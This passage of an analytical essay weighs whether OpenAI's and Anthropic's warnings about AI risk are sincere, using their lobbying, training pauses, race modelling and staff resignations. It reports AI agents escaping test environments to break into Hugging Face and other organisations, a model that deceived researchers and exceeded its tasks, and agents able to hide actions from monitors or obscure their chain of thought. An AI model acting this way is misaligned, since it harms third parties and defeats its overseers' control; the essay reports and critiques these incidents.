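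For most of the period, Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI had more to sell. If fear sold the product, they should also have become stronger. In January 2023 he was still saying that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". In June 2025 he published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that called for work on alignment but dwelt mainly on abundance and on how ordinary the transition felt. This counts against the advertising theory, but his interests may still have shaped his views. He came to see the danger as milder during the two years in which OpenAI became one of the most valuable private companies in the world, even though nobody had solved alignment. He told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so the pressure on him was not simply that of a shareholder, but power and the wish to win can also distort a person's judgement.

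### What OpenAI asked legislators for

Some critics think the warnings are meant to bring about regulation that only large companies can afford to comply with. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal looked like a step toward such regulation, although he told senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source developers. OpenAI's response to actual bills is more informative.

In 2022, before the hearing, OpenAI had told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's planned AI law. *Time* magazine obtained the document and reported in 2023 that parts of the final text matched what the company had asked for. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's bill SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. The bill would have required safety plans from developers who spent more than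 $100 million on training a model, so it covered companies like OpenAI but not smaller ones. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be disastrous for America's lead, although he had proposed something close to that requirement two years earlier. The same year Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI, especially by the states.

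If OpenAI had been using talk of extinction to obtain burdensome rules, it would have welcomed at least one of these laws. Its record better fits the suspicion that it favours regulation in general but opposes specific laws. That is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because people who believe it should accept even imperfect rules for everyone if the alternative is none. OpenAI could fairly reply that fifty state laws are a bad way to govern a global technology, but Congress had passed nothing to take their place. Senators introduced bills in December 2024 and September 2025 that would have put binding safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models, and neither bill advanced.

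Musk did better here. He publicly supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI, and admitted that this would upset some people.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses, then ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or praised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks.

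The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. So worry, at least, does not seem to be a fixed amount that people divide between dangers.

On the evidence so far, the critics are probably wrong about the public, but they could still be right about Congress. The experiments measured what members of the public said shortly after reading some headlines. Legislative time is limited, as are research grants and newspaper front pages, and a senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software.

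### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman on August 3. According to their letter, OpenAI did not know its agents had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop all internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking.

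On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training to ensure safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for successful actions. OpenAI later said that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

Then, on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay that would be an odd advertisement for the company. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. The company avoids training the models on this text, so that they have no direct incentive to hide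 anything in it. But the models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AIs, are getting better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing".

The best reason he saw for training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI, for instance by securing computer systems before attackers reach them. He wrote that OpenAI was working towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this did not make acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively. He asked for mandatory safety standards, voluntary slowdowns and international coordination. This version of the race argument is consistent, because he says openly that he would prefer everyone to slow down. Pachocki also used the essay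 to promote GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just launched, calling it significantly better aligned than an earlier model.

The second pause came two weeks after the essay, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had been probing government websites. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

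Meanwhile OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model did not stay within its authorisation as well as the company wanted. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

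### Conscience, lawyers or quality control?

OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it has not quantified this. Fear of the courts is the obvious alternative explanation for the pause. Fifteen attorneys general were already watching the company, and a second break-in could have been ruinous. On September 29, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

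Legal fear explains the pauses better than it explains the essay. The attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop certain hacking tests, and it also stopped some of its training, perhaps as an extra precaution. But no defence lawyer would want the chief scientist of a company under investigation to write that nobody, his employer included, can safely go on like this for much longer. California sued on November 16. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years while flouting its own safety policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if such warnings are advertising, a prosecutor can use them against the company. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

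Commercial motives explain the shelved model quite well, since business customers do not want software that lies to its users and opens applications without permission. OpenAI could have shelved it without anyone there believing that AI threatens extinction. Both pauses followed incidents in which the company's agents had got loose, so they are evidence of how OpenAI reacts to a visible failure, but weaker evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet caused one. A pause that began before any incident would be much better evidence. Anthropic claims to have made one, a six-week delay to the early training of new models.

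The pauses undercut the popular excuse that any AI company that halts on its own will be ruined. OpenAI, which perhaps had the most to lose, stopped for eleven days, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The New Republic had cited a valuation of $852 billion when it argued that the companies could not stop even if they wanted to, because employees would defect, valuations would crater and investors would sue. Investors might be less forgiving of a year-long pause.

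### November 2026

Since the October restart, OpenAI has kept its most capable models off the internet during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

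On the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, who will examine its models from within the company. Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of that promise. OpenAI may redact confidential information from the report by Apollo Research, one of the assessors, but may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

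Two weeks later, on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman posted that this was not a natural position for him because he loves technological acceleration.

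A ceiling like this would hurt the leader more than its rivals, who could catch up while the leader waited, so it would be a poor way to hold back small competitors. The cost of proving that safeguards work could still burden small firms most. Much also depends on details that have not been settled. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

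Brockman could now easily show that he means it if the political committee he helped to fund started backing candidates who would write these limits into law. Altman may be tested at OpenAI itself. If monitoring keeps getting harder as the models improve, as Pachocki expects, the company will have to decide whether to stop a third time, possibly without a break-in forcing it to do so.

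## Anthropic: building frontier AI in order to influence how it is built

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 for much the same reason Altman had given Musk for starting it. They expected somebody to build powerful AI, and they did not trust the people who were ahead. One of the founders, Dario Amodei, had co-led the team that developed OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth well over $1 trillion, and Amodei had argued at far greater length than Altman or Musk that he was right to build a technology he fears.

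### Four premises

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the strategy, and Amodei's essays have added to it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. A careful company at the frontier can improve safety research, other companies' habits and the law.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race by enough to cancel those gains.
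4. The need to make money does not wear its caution away.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 41% chance of being sound. If the argument is unsound, Anthropic may be doing more harm than good, because it has added a rich competitor to the race. The company describes its position as a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a hostile commenter on Hacker News.

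In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios previewed on January 26, 2026, Amodei argued that AI is coming anyway. He wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for building it is so simple. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian governments would carry on. He thought development could be slowed slightly at most. Democracies could deny their adversaries advanced chips for a few years, then use the lead they gained to build AI more carefully.

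The case for working at the frontier is mainly that some safety research needs large models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the problems it worried about most might arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need large models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but it thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems.

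Matuschak found this unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, his notes on the document. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist or why other laboratories would pay attention to its research. Those were fair complaints in March 2023, but Anthropic now has a record to check them against.

### A model of the race

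*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper by three Oxford researchers, had already modelled how competition affects caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

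A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total if there are n teams. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss:

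s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes complete precautions.

If µ = 1 and e = 0.8, then with two teams s is 1/1.6 = 0.625, and the chance of disaster is 37.5%. With three teams, s is 1/2.4, or about 0.42, and the chance rises to 58%. The third team adds 21 percentage points of risk even though it is exactly as careful as its rivals. This directly challenges the premise that Anthropic's entry does more good than harm.

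The model also suggests how Anthropic could make up for the risk it adds by entering. Risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so the third team does no net harm if it reduces enmity by a third, from 0.8 to 0.53. Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research, but it is easy to add. If research cut by a third the speed that teams lose through precautions, the risk with three teams would again be 37.5%.

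Winning the race carefully is much less promising. If the third team took complete precautions while the others kept theirs at 0.42, it would need a capability lead of 0.58 over both to win, which would happen only 2.4% of the time. Such a team would therefore have to do nearly all its good by influencing the others.

AI companies publish test scores, so they know a good deal about one another's capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's precautions are Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e still at 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead takes precautions of 0.5. If a new team enters only 0.1 behind the leader, the leader's precautions fall to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%. In this version, even a conscientious company raises the chance of disaster by being a close second.

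Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also treats all teams as alike, while Anthropic's argument depends on the company being different from its competitors.

### Did Anthropic hold back?

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research. It may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. Holding Claude back was a sacrifice, and good evidence that the founders meant what they said about the race. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had started to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

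This restraint did not last long. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time. In October 2024 the company released an early AI agent that could operate a computer by itself.

Critics say that Anthropic broke a promise. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, followed by other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly announcing that its policy had changed.

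The published text supports the critics only in part. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That policy was about publishing research, so a company could follow it and still sell the best model in the world. But Anthropic's explanation for holding Claude back makes little sense unless it also thought that releasing a leading model would do harm. Whatever the company promised in private, it no longer aims for second place. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that Amodei praised his staff for building "the most capable AI systems" on the day the company's shares were listed.

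Some critics within the safety movement call Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Their best evidence is that, before starting the company, some of these researchers helped to bring about the powerful AI they say is coming anyway. In 2020 Amodei and several other future founders published the scaling laws, which describe how predictably a model improves with more data, computing power and size. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, although some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He expected OpenAI to delay the release, but it soon sold access to the model. Google, Meta and the large Chinese companies did not commit their full resources to such models until after ChatGPT came out.

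Amodei could reply that others at OpenAI wanted to scale up too, and that nothing he does now can change what happened in 2020. The second point is correct, and it is the only one that matters to someone who judges acts by their consequences. But the episode should affect how much people trust his forecasts. He judged that a careful laboratory could move fast and use the time it gained for safety, but he was wrong about how careful the laboratory would be.

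### Rivals and legislators

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models above certain levels of capability until it had safeguards to match. Amodei hoped to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. Both had safety teams of their own, and the British government was asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the name implies that a company can scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default.

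The clearest case of a rival following Anthropic began in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman responded with his own promise about outside assessors. xAI did not follow Anthropic's example when it released Grok 4, two years after Anthropic published its policy.

Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed but better than OpenAI's. Amodei wrote that the company supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both passed and require the largest developers to disclose how they manage risk. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while OpenAI's president was helping to fund the group's opponents. Anthropic has also pushed for controls on chip exports, against the interests of some of its suppliers.

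OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stronger California bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments that would have limited what the state could do before any harm occurred. After the legislature changed the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has used its preference for "surgical" rules against proposals that were already surgical, citing SB 1047 as an example. He regards the laws Anthropic did support as minimal.

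In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By then he wanted compulsory testing for frontier models, as there is for aeroplanes, and wanted governments to be able to block the release of any model that failed. These rules would constrain Anthropic too, so the proposal is consistent with the race argument, though some readers called it an attempt to outlaw his competitors.

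### The pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, introduced published safety plans and risk reports and dropped the pledge to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its rivals carried on.

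Kaplan's argument follows from the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. The leader in the public version of the race model behaves the same way, taking fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. But Anthropic already believed there was a race when it made the pledge in 2023. Promising to pause required little of the company then, because no model was close to the dangerous thresholds, whereas by 2026 keeping the promise might have required it to actually pause.

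Anthropic made the change 12 days after its $30 billion funding round, though the timing alone proves little. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than quietly breaking it. But one purpose of the pledge was to bind the company in case competition changed its judgement, and a pledge that lapses when competition is close cannot do that.

Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Zvi quotes, accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should always act as though alignment might prove close to impossible, unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Amodei can partly defend himself, because that sentence is mostly about what governments should force on everyone, and he says in the same essay that a credible risk is enough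 for Anthropic to bear significant costs itself. But this defence doesn't apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is about Anthropic's own conduct.

Since February the company has accepted some costs. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A general release would surely have earned more. Anthropic showed restraint in selling a dangerous model, but it had already trained the model, and rivals could see what was possible. Critics like kouteiheika, who fear that the rich and powerful will monopolise AI, see the danger in reserving a model for chosen partners.

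On August 31 Anthropic reported that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside testers and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Like OpenAI's pauses, these seem to be mainly reactions to a visible failure. Anthropic's six-week delay to early training would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm when and why it began.

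Anthropic resisted political pressure more openly than commercial pressure. In early 2026 it clashed with the Pentagon because it refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute put government business at risk, so it is good evidence that the company will sacrifice business for some of its principles. It is weaker evidence that the company would halt development, which would require a far larger sacrifice.

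### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking for a substantial slowdown, which he had called untenable eight months earlier. He proposed outside evaluators within companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He wrote that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if researchers used it for alignment (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

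Amodei's change of mind does not fit the pattern of people's views drifting towards their financial interests. He was about to sell shares in a company whose value depended on rapid growth, and the summer's break-ins gave him new evidence. But asking everyone to slow down requires less sacrifice than slowing down alone, and a joint slowdown would help the leading companies keep their lead.

The essay makes Anthropic's past harder to defend. Suppose that a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, with the benefit spread evenly over the year. Each month of delay would then reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, or save 67 million expected lives out of 8 billion. If Anthropic's competition has brought dangerous AI forward by only one month, its research and influence must have reduced the risk by at least 0.8 points to offset this. They may have done so. But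 in January the phrase "nearly as fast" made Anthropic's participation sound almost harmless, when it covers a delay of many months that would be extremely valuable by Amodei's later reasoning.

His critics had said something similar about the January essay. Zvi read it as a commitment to keep racing, and largely agreed with the reactions of Habryka and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He was dismayed that "the responsible one" among AI companies could see only a path to slight moderation, and that Amodei did not even suggest preparing the means to slow down later. The September essay answers part of this complaint. Altman and Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei, which suggests that the critics had a better sense than he did of what it was possible to ask for.

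The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, objects to the whole enterprise. In it, *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares Amodei's 10–25% chance of catastrophe with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. His figure is at least 10,000 times higher. Amodei can answer that an engineer can choose not to build a bridge, while AI companies cannot stop others from building AI. That reply depends entirely on the premise that AI is coming anyway. The supplement adds that anyone who thought both racing and losing were terrible would at least bring up a treaty. By September Amodei was calling for international cooperation, but Anthropic was already five years old.

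### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

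Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). This is little evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because lawyers list risks in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later claim they weren't warned. A cautious lawyer would have included this risk even if the whole board disbelieved it.

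Revenue is a better measure of the pressure the company is under. Moran reported that it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter. If revenue would otherwise grow another 47% in the next quarter, a training halt that kept it flat would cost Anthropic about $8 billion. The company also raised $26 billion privately from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. All of them sell chips or computing power, so a long halt would hurt them as both investors and suppliers.

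Anthropic has some protection against the pull of profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit, and it created a trust of outsiders with the power to elect a majority of the board. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth also weakens their personal financial motive. *What could be more topical on the EAF* doubts that the governance arrangements would survive real pressure. Nobody can be sure, because there has not yet been a public case in which a very large profit conflicted with the trust's view of safety.

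On listing day Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. That promise is stronger than the February policy, which excused the company from pausing when a competitor was close. If Anthropic loses confidence in a model's safety while a competitor is close, it cannot use that exemption without breaking Amodei's promise.

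### What would refute the strategy

If a leading company stopped training for a year and its rivals did not overtake it or fill the gap, that would be strong evidence against the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. So would an agreement between the United States and China that both sides kept. OpenAI's 11-day pause was too short to show much either way.

Evidence that Anthropic speeds up the race would probably have to come from its rivals' internal messages, perhaps released through a lawsuit as Altman's and Musk's emails were. If those messages showed executives bringing forward training runs or cutting safety tests because of a new Claude model, Anthropic would have to show much larger benefits elsewhere. Its claim to improve research would be weaker if outsiders made the same safety discoveries with smaller models that anyone can download.

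Anthropic would most clearly fail to act with caution if its own staff judged a model unsafe and it trained or released the model anyway because a competitor was about to do the same. The best evidence in its favour would be a refusal that lost it the lead and billions in revenue.

Anthropic named a further test itself in 2023, when it wrote that if alignment proved impossible, its role would be to prove this to the world and help prevent the development of dangerous AI. If alignment were close to impossible, it wrote, it might work to halt progress in the meantime. Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence doesn't prove that alignment is impossible or close to it, but it should count as evidence. Amodei also said that training Claude to almost never violate the spirit of its written principles was a realistic goal for the end of 2026. If the company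 misses that goal, it should become more willing to stop. Meeting the goal would be less informative, because Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

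## Laboratory staff: resigning, staying or joining

A researcher who fears AI cannot order a halt to training, as a chief executive can. She can only decline to help, and the training will probably go on without her. In July 2026 three Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith, signed a public letter asking for a way to slow AI down. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes all three names in a list copied from the letter's website. Six weeks later Coxon resigned. Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic.

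### Two resignations

Coxon, who is 27, worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic, and announced his departure on September 8, 2026. Anthropic's employees keep their shares only if they stay for at least six months, so he lost his. He told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he therefore had nothing more to gain from talking up the company's valuation. Ten weeks after he announced his departure, Anthropic went public and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama (2026).

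The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that Coxon had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. But he worried that the pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip checks later.

Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he had accused of acting irresponsibly. At Stanford on November 9, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he didn't give them up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. According to NDTV, he added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, though he had not named them when he spoke to AFP for The Standard (2026).

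His first answer was a poor one for someone who judges acts by their consequences, since a safety organisation could use the money. But liking money is ordinary, and people who like money can also be afraid of dying. Holding the shares even gives him a reason to keep quiet, because they will probably be worth less if governments slow OpenAI down, as he wants them to.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, without specifying a time frame. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused. *The New York Times* reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, and he said that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists published the terms that May, OpenAI apologised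 and said that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, so he didn't lose the money. He could not have known this when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the risk.

### Staying and joining

Hubinger's p(doom) was more than 10% within a decade, much lower than Kokotajlo's, but that difference does not explain why one stayed and the other left. Hubinger leads a team that looks for ways Anthropic's own safety methods could fail. If he thinks this work lowers the risk, he has a reason to stay if he puts the risk at 10%, and a stronger one if he puts it at 70%. He also made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss. Readers may suspect a grudge when a man who has just resigned says that his colleagues expect a catastrophe, but they have little reason to suspect one when a senior colleague confirms it and keeps his job.

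Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the principles that Claude should follow. He had spent the previous seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He described his doubts about the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, at such length that some readers took it for an argument against going. He gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future, and wrote that nobody, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living human, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

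He went because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help. He believes, without much confidence, that Anthropic does more good than harm. He also thinks he could rightly work for a harmful company if his own work there did good. He names Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seems to him to do good.

Carlsmith raised a serious objection to his own project. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their written principles, and better principles would not help with those. He gave this some weight, but replied that a model might also cause a catastrophe by following its principles in a way nobody intended. The principles could also affect how easily people misuse a model to seize power.

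One commenter wrote that Carlsmith was straining to justify taking the job. Another answered that he simply weighed the objections differently, which seems fairer. The first commenter had a stronger point that Carlsmith, who writes well and is not widely known outside his field, might have done more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith published answers to the general objections, but he declines to explain his thinking on whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, which he says is the source of much of his uncertainty.

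Paul Christiano joined the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon's post, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Christiano, who holds no OpenAI shares, led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the American government's centre for testing AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year and 15% within three years, but warned that these numbers did not come from a precise model.

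Christiano sits on the board's safety committee. A commenter on his statement quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, under which the committee can halt the release of a model. That is far more power than an ordinary employee has. But another commenter pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

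### What difference does one employee make?

If you turn down a job, somebody else may take it. The effect of accepting is therefore the difference between two people:

effect of taking the job = your effect in it − the effect of whoever would otherwise hold it

The difference someone makes by taking a job depends on what the next candidate would have done in it, which is known as replaceability. Suppose Anna would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million in a safety job, and Ben, the runner-up, would lower it by 8 in a million. If Anna takes the job instead of Ben, the risk falls by a further 2 in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 16,000 expected lives, a fifth of the 80,000 she might have claimed if she ignored Ben.

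But whichever of them doesn't get the job will do something else. If Anna would lower the risk by 4 in a million at a non-profit, and Ben by 3, the totals are

Anna hired: 10 + 3 = 13
Ben hired: 8 + 4 = 12

Anna should still take the job, though the gain has shrunk to 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected lives. If she could achieve 6 in a million at the non-profit, she should leave the job to Ben. If the company would leave the post empty rather than hire Ben, the gain from her joining is 10 + 3 − (4 + 3) = 6 in a million, or 48,000 expected lives.

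The same formula can excuse taking a job that makes models more capable. Clara would raise the risk by 10 in a million by bringing dangerous AI closer. If she turned the job down, Dan would take it and raise the risk by 9 in a million. Clara's taking the job then adds only 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths, and donating to a good cause might seem to make up for that. Coxon was attacking this excuse when he asked his colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

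The excuse needs a Dan. A company with more money than good applicants will hire everyone who is good enough, so if Clara refuses, it has one researcher fewer. The harm she does by joining is then the full 10 in a million, or 80,000 expected deaths. If there is a 50% chance that the company finds Dan, the figure is

10 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 in a million

or 44,000. Laboratories recruit for safety and for capabilities from much the same pool of people. An employee who says that nobody could replace him in his safety work, and that his friend's work on capabilities would get done by somebody anyway, needs to explain why the two jobs differ.

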